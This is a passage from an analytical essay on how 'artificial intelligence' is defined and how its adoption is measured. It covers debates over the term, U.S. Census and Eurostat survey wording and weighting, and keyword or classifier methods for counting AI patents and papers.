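| Nothing, because nobody looks at the results | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who counts programs finds ten adopters in both years and reports that nothing spread. Counting arrangements instead shows that automatic stops went from three offices to seven, because four offices saved money by removing the clerk. Claimants would care far more about this change, which purchase records would not reveal.

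The wide view causes a problem for a researcher who takes it literally. Hagerty and Rubinov write that AI takes distinct forms in different places. No two of these offices have the same staff or customers, so each would have its own AI, present in one office out of ten and unable to spread to the others. Diffusion research needs something that stays recognisably the same as it spreads. The table works because it ignores almost everything about each office except what follows a flag.

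Widening the system also makes it harder to exclude cases. Nate, the shopping app whose contractors allegedly made its purchases by hand, was an arrangement of software, workers and rules. To exclude it, Johnson and Verdicchio would have to rely on their description of the artefacts, which achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying the steps, so they would still need a definition of the machine.

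A diffusion researcher would do better to count programs and record the arrangement around each one, especially who can overrule the program and what happens to the people its errors affect. The people the programs are used on need a separate count, because an office is one adopter whether it has 500 claimants or 50,000, and the claimants are not adopters themselves.

### Doing without the word

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) deliberately does not define the term. She argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, translate, transcribe speech and match faces, and even to programs claimed to identify criminals from photographs. She thinks the shared name suggests that a single technology does all this, which creates "the illusion of something that can learn flexibly".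 In her view, these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose.

That fairly describes a face matcher or a protein predictor, but it describes chatbots poorly. Claude, for example, edits emails, plans trips and writes software. A single family of models now does much of what is on Bender's list, so not every system is purpose-built anymore, though the term "artificial intelligence" still covers many systems that have little to do with one another.

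Bender also thinks "AI" was a marketing term from the start. McCarthy's group wanted money for a mixture of problems, including neural networks, programming languages and the difficulty of computations, and needed a name that would appeal to a funder. The new name also separated them from cybernetics, the field associated with Norbert Wiener. McCarthy confirmed this in 1988, writing that he had wanted to avoid accepting Wiener as a guru "or having to argue with him" (quoted in Willison's *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Newell and Simon, who were also at Dartmouth, preferred "complex information processing" and went on using it for some years, according to *The term AI has a clear meaning*, an AI Myths web page titled after the myth it corrects.

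The origin of a name doesn't settle whether it refers to anything real. In the Icelandic sagas, Erik the Red names a newly found land Greenland to attract settlers, and the island exists. But an island has a clear boundary, and Bender argues that AI does not. She says general definitions rely on comparison with people, which leaves it unclear whether a system is AI because it does something that previously only people could do, or only if it can do everything people can. The reference date suggested earlier answers part of this by fixing what "previously" means.

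Bender does not object to definitions made for a particular task. She warns that discussions of AI risk incoherence without working definitions "for the purposes at hand." A diffusion researcher provides such a definition by listing the techniques a study covers.

Others would drop the term entirely. Dahlke cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's 2023 *New Yorker* essay "There Is No A.I." According to its subtitle, there are ways to control the new technology, but people first have to stop mythologising it. Dahlke interprets Lanier as proposing that people refer to more specific algorithmic technologies instead.

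Predictim, a company that closed after public criticism, told parents that its advanced artificial intelligence could screen babysitters, and it scored candidates for risks such as drug abuse, bullying and "attitude". AI Myths rewrites the pitch without the term "artificial intelligence", saying that Predictim ran language software over candidates' social media posts and image software over their pictures. A parent who reads that version can ask whether the program might mistake a joke for a threat, or a beach photograph for an explicit one. British police had a nudity detector that kept making a similar mistake, confusing sand dunes with naked bodies. Some of what AI Myths says about the limits of language software is out of date, including its claim that such software can't appreciate irony, but the rewritten pitch is still more informative.

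The broader substitutes that AI Myths suggests are less successful. One is "automated decision system", which the research institute AI Now defines as a system that aids or replaces a decision process people would otherwise carry out. AI Now's example, a program that assigns pupils to schools, could work with a few fixed rules. "Aids or replaces" is also very close to Dahlke's "automate" and "augment". "Automated decision system" is therefore another umbrella term, and its boundaries are as unclear as those of "artificial intelligence".

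Replacing "AI" with "software" has drawbacks too. *How (Not) to Talk about AI*, an anthropology blog post from CASTAC, starts from an article in *The Atlantic* by Ian Bogost, who argued that many products sold as AI are just software. CASTAC agrees that this argument counters much of the hype, but sees two risks. AI researchers can reply that critics move the goalposts whenever a program succeeds, as they did over chess. And "software" leads easily to "tool", a word that technology companies like because it suggests that users are in charge. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used "tool" ten times in a manifesto that mentioned AI seven times.

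CASTAC prefers to describe AI as an assemblage of programs and the people who feed and supervise them. Many of these people are out of sight, which makes the technology look autonomous. This view is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's, and CASTAC shares Bender's suspicion that a single name hides what is going on. It still hesitates to give up the name, because talk of AI at least gets people thinking about political issues such as the loss of good jobs.

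Specific terms make it harder for a diffusion study to report a total. Suppose that out of 100 firms, 30 use a chatbot, 20 use fraud detection and 15 use cameras that inspect products. Each rate is clear, but they can't be added, because some firms use more than one of these. If 12 firms use exactly two and 4 use all three, then 29 use exactly one, and the total is 29 + 12 + 4 = 45 firms. The researcher can report this without the word "AI", as the number of firms using at least one of the three. But if, a year later, firms start buying something that isn't on the list, the researcher has to decide whether it belongs there.

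### Reasons to keep an umbrella

Governments now fund much basic research because they expect it to help with practical problems. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, argue that umbrella terms make this funding possible. A label such as "nanotechnology" groups many areas of research and connects them to the concerns of politicians and the public. The promise attached to the label brings in money and puts pressure on scientists to do work relevant to society.

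Britain's research councils presented nanotechnology as a "Grand Challenge" and cited an estimate that products incorporating it would contribute $1 trillion to the world economy by 2015. The field covers so many techniques that the councils and the European Commission began to use the plural "nanotechnologies". Sustainability research has struggled more to become a single field, partly because it has several competing names, including "earth system science" and "global change research".

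Dahlke uses this account to defend the term "AI", and adds that umbrella terms let social scientists coordinate their study of large-scale effects, such as those on a whole economy. But Rip and Voß's account supports Bender about as well as it does Dahlke. A label that bundles unlike projects and promises benefits to raise funds is more or less what she means by a marketing term. Rip and Voß also describe how governments and cities in the 1990s paid for "information superhighway" projects that didn't work, blamed the failures on particular circumstances, and paid for more.

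Bender's account leaves out the pressure that society can put on scientists and companies in return. The EU has attached legal duties to AI as a whole. A law written entirely in Lanier's specific terms could miss new techniques, as could the list of techniques that EU lawmakers dropped.

Dahlke's other defence of the term is that language is collective. Dahlke accepts that specific terms may suit a computer scientist, but calls a campaign to drop "AI" "esoteric" because the term is so popular. Newell and Simon's experience supports this, since their phrase disappeared even though they were among the field's founders. But usage does change. Willison recalls that five to ten years before 2024, people who built these systems tended to say "machine learning" or "deep learning", and Bender notes that work on particular tasks continued during AI winters, often without being called AI. Builders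 returned to "AI" as language models made it seem apt again. Funding and products seem to have influenced usage more than scholars' advice has.

AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 report by a Stanford University study panel, suggests that the lack of a precise, universally accepted definition "probably has helped the field to grow". Krafft and colleagues credit the sentence to Philip Agre, a former AI researcher who became a critic of the field, but the panel wrote it. AI100 gives no evidence for the claim, and evidence would be hard to find because nobody can rerun the field's history with a better definition. Bender's account of that history partly counts against the claim, since American and British funders cut their support after reports in 1966 and 1973 contrasted great enthusiasm with poor results.

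Vague words also caused trouble among AI researchers. They used "planning" both for a particular family of algorithms and for almost any orderly behaviour. A colleague who doubted that people produce their everyday behaviour by running such an algorithm therefore seemed to deny that the behaviour had any order.

The Stanford panel kept a definition, adopting one from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who described intelligence as what enables something to function "appropriately and with foresight in its environment". The panel put calculators and human brains on the same spectrum, where they differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. This gives researchers a direction to work in, but a survey that used the spectrum without setting a threshold would count every office with a calculator as using AI.

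Willison's case for the word is more practical. A software developer who writes about language models, he had to explain "large language model" at the start of every article, whereas readers already knew "AI". People were also starting to coin other specific terms, such as "large multimodal model" for systems that handle more than text. He first told others to stop objecting to "AI". Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he apologised for attacking a straw man. He accepted that there were many good arguments against the term and described his own use of it as a personal decision to give in to "the larger cultural momentum".

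That decision is sensible for someone whose readers already use the word. His suggestion for avoiding confusion with science fiction is less convincing. He proposed telling people that ChatGPT isn't artificial general intelligence (AGI), a claim he thought in 2024 that nobody could dispute. But he also called AGI "infuriatingly hard to define", and a term that vague can't reassure people much.

### Which of these disputes evidence could settle

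Some of the disagreements are about facts. Anyone with access to the engineers' records can check whether a face matcher and a chatbot use related techniques. Researchers could test whether the name misleads people. They could show two groups of parents Predictim's pitch, with "advanced artificial intelligence" in one version and "a program that scans social media posts" in the other, and compare how many in each group would rely on the score. Testing Hagerty and Rubinov's claim about different societies requires the fieldwork they call for.

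Evidence would not settle other disagreements. Dahlke could accept everything Johnson and Verdicchio report about the people around a program and still prefer a word for the program alone. Bender could accept Rip and Voß's history of labels and still think that the harm from the promises outweighs the good from the public pressure.

Bender's claim that "AI" names nothing coherent depends on what makes a category coherent. "Medicine" covers aspirin, vaccines and insulin, which work in different ways, but the word is useful because people take all three to treat or prevent illness. Dahlke hoped that purpose would unite AI in the same way, and Bender gives no reason why it couldn't in principle. Dahlke's attempt fails because its purpose clause also fits washing machines and calculators. Researchers who want to keep the category therefore have to rely mainly on technique, where the systems differ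 most.

Rip and Voß point out that scholarly attention to an umbrella term reinforces its status, even when the scholars are taking it apart. Every published adoption rate for "AI" makes it look a little more like one thing that firms either have or lack. Researchers can easily reduce this effect by printing the separate rates for chatbots, fraud detection and cameras next to the total.

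## How survey wording changes the measured spread of AI

Most adoption rates for firms come from surveys, and a survey question serves as an operational definition whether or not its writers intended one. A firm counts as an AI user if the respondent ticks "Yes". That answer depends on which technologies the form mentions, which uses count, what period the question covers, and whether it concerns the firm or its staff. The borderline cases called for these same four choices, plus a reference date.

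The United States offers a good test of how much the part about uses matters, because its Census Bureau rewrote only that part in November 2025.

### What the Census Bureau and Eurostat ask

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers American businesses with employees, except farms. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample contains about 1.2 million businesses in six groups. Each group reports every 12 weeks for a year, so the Bureau has new results every two weeks. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the comparable European survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the two surveys.

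| Part of the question | Census Bureau until November 2025 | Census Bureau from 17 November 2025 | Eurostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | "Artificial Intelligence", with four examples | The same | Eight named technologies |
| Uses that count | Producing goods or services | Any business function | Any business purpose |
| Period | The last two weeks | The same | Present use |
| Unit | Businesses of any size with employees | The same | Firms with at least 10 employees |

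The U.S. Census Bureau's question gave four examples of AI (machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition) followed by "etc.", which left managers to decide what else counted. A footnote in the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire added a definition based on human abilities, software "able to perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence", and a longer list of examples that included data analytics. A shopkeeper might reasonably count a sales forecast in a spreadsheet as AI after reading the footnote, but probably wouldn't after reading only the question.

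Managers seem to report what they recognise as AI rather than strictly apply any technical definition. Many people don't think of a spam filter as AI, but one built on a neural network infers concepts from data. If that is the test, almost every firm with email uses AI, and adoption should be close to 100 per cent.

The two-week period also affects the answers. If a firm uses a chatbot one day a month to write its newsletter, that day falls within a given two weeks a little less than half the time. A manager who answers accurately will therefore say "No" to the Census Bureau more often than not, but could say "Yes" to Eurostat every time.

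### From production to any business function

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, explains that the Bureau kept the old American wording narrow to capture significant use. There is a case for this. Goldschlag, who writes for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, compares a business whose workers need AI to produce what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both could be said to use AI, "but clearly not in the same way". By the narrow measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025.

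But the narrow wording left out much of what people do with chatbots. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts AI in production with simple tasks such as drafting emails. A manager whose staff used a chatbot only for emails and adverts could correctly answer "No".

In 2025 the Bureau's staff interviewed managers as they worked through a draft set of extra AI questions that covered more than production. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Generic Information Collection Request* describes a plan for up to 30 interviews of no more than 45 minutes, with priority for companies that had already reported using AI. So few interviews can show that a manager might misunderstand a question, but not how many managers do. The Bureau finished the interviews on 20 June 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025). It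 then expanded the extra questions to cover more business functions and added new ones about employees' own use of AI.

From 17 November 2025 the main question also asked about AI "in any of its business functions". The examples and the two-week period stayed the same. Measured adoption rose from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent.

Some of that rise could be real growth, because the federal government shutdown left a gap of about two months between the last results under the old wording and the first under the new. Allen reports that the old rate grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025, which puts it at about 9.6 per cent that month. Two more months at that pace would have added about 0.7 points. Use has grown roughly twice as fast under the new wording, which would have added 1.4 points over the same period. The first result under the new wording was 17.3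 per cent, 7.7 points higher than in September, so even at the faster pace, growth explains less than a fifth of the jump.

The effect varied widely by industry. Allen reports that the measured rate rose by 47 per cent in professional services, such as law and consulting, and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. Combining these figures with the increases in percentage points gives the approximate rates before and after.

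| Industry | Old wording | New wording | Rise in points | Rise in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 23% | 33% | 10.6 | 47% |
| Manufacturing | 5% | 12% | 7.5 | 159% |

The new wording raised reported AI use by more percentage points in professional services than in manufacturing, but by a larger proportion in manufacturing. Professional firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, and less than three times as likely under the new one. This is probably because the old question asked about using AI to produce goods or services. It already covered a consultant who drafts a client's report with AI, but not a furniture factory that writes its adverts with AI. A study that compared industries in 2024 would therefore have exaggerated how far factories lagged behind in relative terms.

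Allen also found a clearer rise in AI use with firm size under the new question. Under the old one, rates were similar among firms with 1 to 49, 50 to 99 and 100 to 249 employees. A big company has more departments where somebody might use AI, such as a legal team or a press office, and the old question did not cover most of them.

The change in wording affects how to read a supposed slump in AI use. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on the Bureau's data, in which use among firms with 250 or more employees slipped from about 14 to 12 per cent over the summer. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) redrew the chart a year later. In the new version, use among firms of that size was around 30 per cent by February 2026 and 40.7 per cent by October, all under the new wording. The old series can't show whether big firms cut back on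 AI overall in the summer of 2025 or only in production, while their marketing departments used more.

### The extra questions that began on the same day

On 17 November, the Bureau also added a supplement of detailed AI questions, which ran until 8 February 2026. If the supplement encouraged managers to answer "Yes", it caused part of the increase that might be attributed to the new wording.

The order of the questions makes this less likely. The reworded question was number 23, and the supplement began at number 24 with a list of 15 business functions, from finance to legal compliance, so managers couldn't take hints from the list unless they read ahead. But the opening page had already told them that the survey included questions about AI and would take 20 minutes, compared with about nine for the ordinary survey. Managers with no interest in AI may have been more likely to give up, which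 would have raised the share of AI users among those who finished.

If the supplement had inflated the rate, the rate should have fallen once the supplement ended. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the fortnightly results, which can be used to check this. Each group of businesses reports every 12 weeks, so two surveys 12 weeks apart, one with the supplement and one without it, should cover the same group.

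| Period ending (with supplement) | Used AI | Period ending (12 weeks later, without it) | Used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | 8 February 2026 | 17.5% |
| 30 November 2025 | 17.2% | 22 February 2026 | 18.2% |
| 14 December 2025 | 17.8% | 8 March 2026 | 18.9% |
| 28 December 2025 | 17.7% | 22 March 2026 | 19.1% |
| 11 January 2026 | 18.2% | 5 April 2026 | 19.8% |
| 25 January 2026 | 18.9% | 19 April 2026 | 19.8% |

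The drop from 18.9 to 17.5 per cent when the supplement ended is a comparison between different groups. The group that reported 17.5 per cent had reported 17.3 per cent with the supplement, and every group reported more use the second time. Managers who had read through 15 business functions might have remembered them 12 weeks later, so the supplement could still have had a lasting effect. That effect would have had to be large to account for much of a jump of more than 7 points.

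The supplement also shows what the old question missed. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 52 per cent of the firms using AI used it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development, and 41 per cent in information technology. Production was among the least common functions. Most AI-using firms (57 per cent) used it in no more than three functions, so a question restricted to one function could easily miss them.

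One question in the supplement was close to Dahlke's purpose clause. It asked whether AI had performed a task previously done by an employee, enhanced a task an employee still did, or introduced a new task. About two thirds of AI-using firms had only enhanced existing tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number, according to a poster by Bonney and colleagues. The Bureau asked this question only after establishing that a firm used AI, so the answers don't affect the number of adopters counted. The Bureau also asked whether AI had taken over work from existing software or equipment, which Dahlke's clause doesn't mention.

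### Why Europe's question finds more AI

Before the rewording, Europe seemed far ahead. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), Eurostat put the share of EU firms using AI at 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 19.95 per cent in 2025. The American rate was about 7 per cent in early 2025. Yet American workers were more likely than European workers to use AI at work.

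In the St. Louis Fed's explanation, 35 per cent of EU firms that use AI use it for marketing or sales, 31 per cent for organising business processes, 23 per cent for accounting and only about 21 per cent for production. The EU rate of AI use for any purpose is therefore about five times the rate for production. The rate for production alone was about 4 per cent, lower than the American rate, which only Austria and Sweden exceeded.

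The St. Louis Fed then used the European relationship to estimate what the American survey would have found with a broad question. A 7 per cent rate of use in production implied a 34 per cent rate for any purpose, about the level of the Netherlands. When the Census Bureau asked the broad question in November, it found 17 per cent, half the projection. The true shortfall is larger because American use had grown in the meantime, and the October production rate of about 10 per cent would have implied 45.4 per cent for any purpose.

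A broader purpose clause multiplied the measured rate by about 1.8 in the United States, whereas the European data suggested a factor of nearly 5. Firm size doesn't explain the difference. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but the St. Louis Fed found that leaving them out of the American data has no major effect. Uncertain managers don't explain it either. About 10 or 11 per cent of American respondents answered "Do not know" in late 2025, and if all of them had used AI, the rate would still have been only about 28 per cent.

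The St. Louis Fed puts more weight on Eurostat's list of technologies. The American survey asks one general question with a few examples, while Eurostat asks about eight technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and software that generates language. A manager who wouldn't say the firm uses AI might remember that its phone system transcribes calls. The St. Louis Fed cites the Census Bureau's two AI supplements as evidence. One asked about more technologies and the other about more business functions, and both found higher adoption than the main question.

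Allen suggests that habit may also matter, because businesses that had answered the Census Bureau's old question may still have thought of it as referring to substantial use. The two-week period should lower the American rate too, by missing occasional users.

The projection may also have compared two different things, since the American question covered producing goods *or services*, while the European figure was for production processes. An American accountancy firm that used AI to prepare clients' accounts could answer "Yes" to the old question, whereas a European firm might report the same work under accounting. The old American rate would then have included some uses that Europeans reported under other headings, leaving fewer for the new wording to add. The modest jump in professional services fits this explanation. Researchers could check it in the supplement, which has separate rows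 for producing goods and providing services.

The St. Louis Fed concludes that the disconnect between firms and workers in the American data was "mostly illusory". That conclusion depends on the projected 34 per cent, which is close to the 35 to 40 per cent of workers who used AI on the job. The measured 17 per cent is well below that range, and the remaining gap comes more from what the surveys count than from the purpose clause.

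### Counting firms, jobs and workers

Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18 per cent of firms used AI. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives, found that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that used it. The Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individuals, found that 41 per cent of the workforce used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for work.

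The 78 per cent figure is weighted by employment, so a firm with 1,000 employees counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. The weighting makes a large difference in the United States, where most firms are tiny but most people work for large ones. The table below combines Allen's figures for firms and jobs with Willison's averages of AI use in the six Census surveys up to 4 October 2026.

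| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting each rate of use by the share of firms gives about 23 per cent, while weighting by the share of jobs gives about 34 per cent. The firms' answers are the same in both calculations, so the 11-point difference comes entirely from weighting. Bonney and colleagues, who could weight each firm separately, found a larger effect in the winter of 2025–26, when the rate was 18 per cent weighted by firms and 32 per cent weighted by employment. Within the largest size class, the biggest firms employ the most people and are probably the most likely to use AI.

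Allen thinks the biggest reason the three figures disagree is probably that the surveys use different samples and count different things. Those differences can explain only part of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 per cent, which still leaves a gap of 46 points.

Large firms alone can't explain the rest of the gap. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, and smaller firms used it at the rates in the table, which are higher than those of late 2025, AI-using firms would employ only about 68 per cent of workers. The large firms would account for 56 per cent and the others for about 12 per cent. The executives' figure was 78 per cent, so they must have reported AI at many firms similar to those where the Census Bureau's respondents reported none.

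| Change in method | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Count AI in any business function, not only in production | 10% | 17% |
| Weight the Census answers by employment | 18% | 32% |
| Use the executives' survey, also weighted by employment | 32% | 78% |

Some of this last difference may come from who answers. Executives may know about projects that the person completing a Census form doesn't. Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure. Only about 10 per cent of businesses responded to the Census Bureau's survey in the supplement period. The Bureau adjusts for businesses that don't respond, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, but it doesn't edit the answers it gets. Adjustment can't fully correct the result if AI users are more or less willing to respond than similar firms that don't use it.

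The executives may also have been counting very light use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. A manager at such a firm could truthfully answer "Yes" or "No" to the Census question, depending on how substantial they think the use must be to count.

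The figure for workers, 41 per cent, is a different measure. If 30 people in a firm of 100 use a chatbot, the firm adds 30 to a count of workers who use AI, 100 to an employment-weighted count and one to a count of firms. An employment-weighted rate should therefore be well above the rate for workers, unless everyone in the adopting firms uses AI.

Using Census data, Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, which accounted for 41 per cent of employment. If 41 per cent of the workforce also uses generative AI at work, then practically every employee of those firms must use it and nobody else does, which is hard to believe. Part of the mismatch may arise because the Census survey covers only businesses with employees, which leaves out government staff and the self-employed. But the simplest explanation is that many people use AI at work without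 the knowledge of the person who fills in the Census form.

Allen doubts that such unreported use ("shadow AI") is still a major cause of the differences between surveys, because executives already report so much AI. But there is a hint of it in their answers too. Based on those answers, 54 per cent of the labour force works at firms that use large language models. If 41 per cent of the workforce uses generative AI, about three quarters of the people at those firms must use it, unless some of the users work elsewhere.

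The amount of use a survey requires before it counts someone as a user changes the figure for workers as much as the purpose clause changed the figure for firms. In November 2025, 40.7 per cent of the workforce used generative AI for work at all, 35.2 per cent had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12 per cent had used it every day that week. A newspaper could report any of these as the share of workers who use AI.

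Each survey suits a different use. A government that wants to help small businesses take up AI needs the share of firms that use it, because a few hundred large companies would dominate an employment-weighted rate. A trade union would learn more from the share of workers who use it. The executives' figure is best used, as Allen recommends, as an upper limit on how many people work somewhere that gives them access to AI.

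### Asking about "Super Intelligence"

In October 2026 the Census Bureau replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Donald Trump had signed an executive order in September telling federal agencies to make this change in their documents. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order applies the new name to whatever the United States Code already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition, which the order did not change, still refers to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023.

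Since 19 October the Bureau has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The period and the purpose clause are unchanged, but the examples are new. The list, which Willison reproduces, includes data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service, forecasting, pricing and quality control. The examples are now mostly uses rather than techniques, so the list partly serves as a purpose clause. A manager who doesn't know whether the firm uses machine learning probably knows whether it uses software to set prices. But the word "forecasting" could also lead the shopkeeper with the spreadsheet to answer "Yes", if the shopkeeper thinks the spreadsheet is "SI-powered".

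The measured rate barely changed when the survey adopted the name "superintelligence". In Kent Applied's table, it was 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2 and 25.0 per cent in the first two with the new one. The rate had risen by an average of about 0.3 points per survey over the previous 11 months, and that trend would have taken it to 25.2 per cent by the second survey with the new name. The 0.2-point difference is smaller than the usual movement from one survey to the next. In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. If managers had taken the new name in that sense, they would have answered "No" and the rate would have fallen sharply.

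The stable rate doesn't prove that the name makes no difference, because the Bureau changed the examples at the same time. An unfamiliar name could have reduced the number of "Yes" answers while clearer examples raised it by about as much. Uncertainty seems to have grown. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of businesses were unsure after the renaming, compared with the 10 or 11 per cent that Allen found a year earlier. It adds that nobody has established a link with the new name. Since the share of "Yes" answers held steady, most of the newly uncertain managers would probably have answered "No" before.

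Businesses' forecasts suggest that they could answer the November 2025 wording of the question consistently. A working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, compares how many firms expected to use AI with how many reported using it six months later. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21 per cent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Forecasts were much less accurate in 2023, when firms expected the share of AI users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent.

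The "No" answers are harder to interpret. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to their operations. A roofing company may be right about that, or its manager may be thinking only of robots on roofs and not of the program that sorts the company's email or suggests replies to customers. A count based on company websites or patents depends on someone else's idea of AI instead of the manager's.

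The latest American figure for AI use is 25.0 per cent of businesses, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. Eurostat's latest is 19.95 per cent, for 2025, up from 7.7 per cent in 2021. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives a range from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8 per cent of firms. The 5-point gap between the American and European figures is not reliable evidence that American firms have overtaken European ones. The American figure is about a year newer, includes the smallest firms, covers only two weeks and rests on a general question about a technology with a new name. The comparison within Europe is safer, because firms in Romania and Denmark answered questions about the same eight technologies.

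## Counting AI in patents, company websites and research papers

Researchers who search documents instead of surveying managers don't depend on what managers understand by "AI", but they still have to decide which documents count as AI-related. Most use either a list of search terms or a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort documents into categories. That list or classifier is the study's operational definition of AI, even if the researchers quote a different one in their introduction.

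### Searching, checking and counting

These studies mostly follow the same steps. The researchers choose search terms, such as "neural network", or ask experts to label a few thousand documents as AI or not AI. A computer then finds every document that contains the terms, or sorts the remaining documents by how closely they resemble the labelled ones. The researchers read a sample of the results to see how often the computer was right, then count the documents identified as AI.

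The choice of search terms decides whether borderline techniques count as AI, with no need to argue each case. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) lists search terms that come partly from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. They include "expert system", "fuzzy logic" and "logistic regression". A researcher who uses this list counts logistic regression as AI, though the European Commission may have excluded it.

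Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patents fit a researcher's written definition of AI. A search for two terms flags 80 patents. The researcher reads them and finds that 60 fit the definition and 20 don't. One of the 20 is a patent for a server cooling system that mentions machine learning only as something the servers might run. Precision is the share of flagged documents that fit the definition, here 60/80 = 75 per cent. Recall is the share of documents fitting the definition that the search flags, here 60/100 = 60 per cent. The 40 patents the search missed might describe a "trained model" without using either search term.

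The count of 80 makes the search look more accurate than it is, because the 20 wrong patents partly offset the 40 missing ones. A researcher who knows both rates can correct the total, since 80 × 0.75 / 0.60 = 100. But the correction doesn't identify the wrong or missing patents, so a study of which firms own AI patents would still name some wrong firms.

Recall is the harder rate to measure, because the researcher has to look for AI in the unflagged documents. In this example, 40 of the 920 unflagged patents are AI. A random sample of 100 of them would contain about four, but it could easily contain two or six. The researcher would then estimate recall at 77 or 52 per cent instead of the true 60.

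Some researchers instead report accuracy, the share of all documents that the computer sorted correctly. The search in the example sorted 940 of the 1,000 patents correctly, but even a search that flagged nothing would have sorted 900 correctly.

### Expert labels, and labels from language models

Experts can define AI by labelling papers instead of writing a definition. According to Sun and colleagues, Murdick and colleagues proposed principles for defining AI in 2020 and presented a definition of AI research that used machine learning to draw on the judgements of AI experts. Under this kind of definition, a paper counts as AI if it resembles papers that experts have accepted. Researchers don't have to explain phrases such as "infer concepts", and they can include new techniques by asking experts to label newer papers. The drawback is that critics have no wording to challenge and can dispute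 only particular labels or the choice of experts. Murdick and colleagues also discussed what their definition implied about international competition in AI. In comparisons between countries, experts who know one country's research better than another's could bias the result.

Experts can agree closely on which research papers count as AI. For *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), three experts independently labelled each paper in a sample from six disciplines. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.964, compared with 0.46 for people who sorted ChatGPT conversations by topic. A classifier then reached an F1 score of 0.875 against the experts' labels. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and would be 0.67 for the patent search above. The experts all had experience of AI research, so their agreement suggests that people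 with similar training use the term "AI" in similar ways. Lawyers or managers might not agree with them.

A definition matters most for disputed documents. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) searched for AI articles with a long list of terms that included "variable selection" and "traffic flow prediction", which would also find many articles on ordinary statistics. Researchers then labelled 4,000 of the articles by hand, following a published definition with many examples. When the labellers couldn't agree, they asked an AI expert from Zhejiang University to decide, so the classification of the hardest articles depended on one person's idea of AI.

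Some researchers now get their labels from language models. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* (2025) filtered patents by keywords and patent-office categories, used a language model to label each one as AI or not, and trained a classifier on those labels to make the final decisions. This is much cheaper than paying experts, but the classifier can learn the language model's mistakes.

The choice of model can greatly affect accuracy. *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026) compared two of OpenAI's models with human judgements on a subset of European trademarks. GPT-4o-mini was right 19 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 per cent. Tossing a coin would have given about 50 per cent, so the subset probably contained mostly cases that GPT-4o-mini tends to get wrong, and that model may be much more accurate on trademarks in general.

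### Four ways to find AI patents

In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) applied four existing methods to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. One of the methods is a classifier from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

| Method | What makes a patent AI | Patents found | Growth, 2010–2019 |
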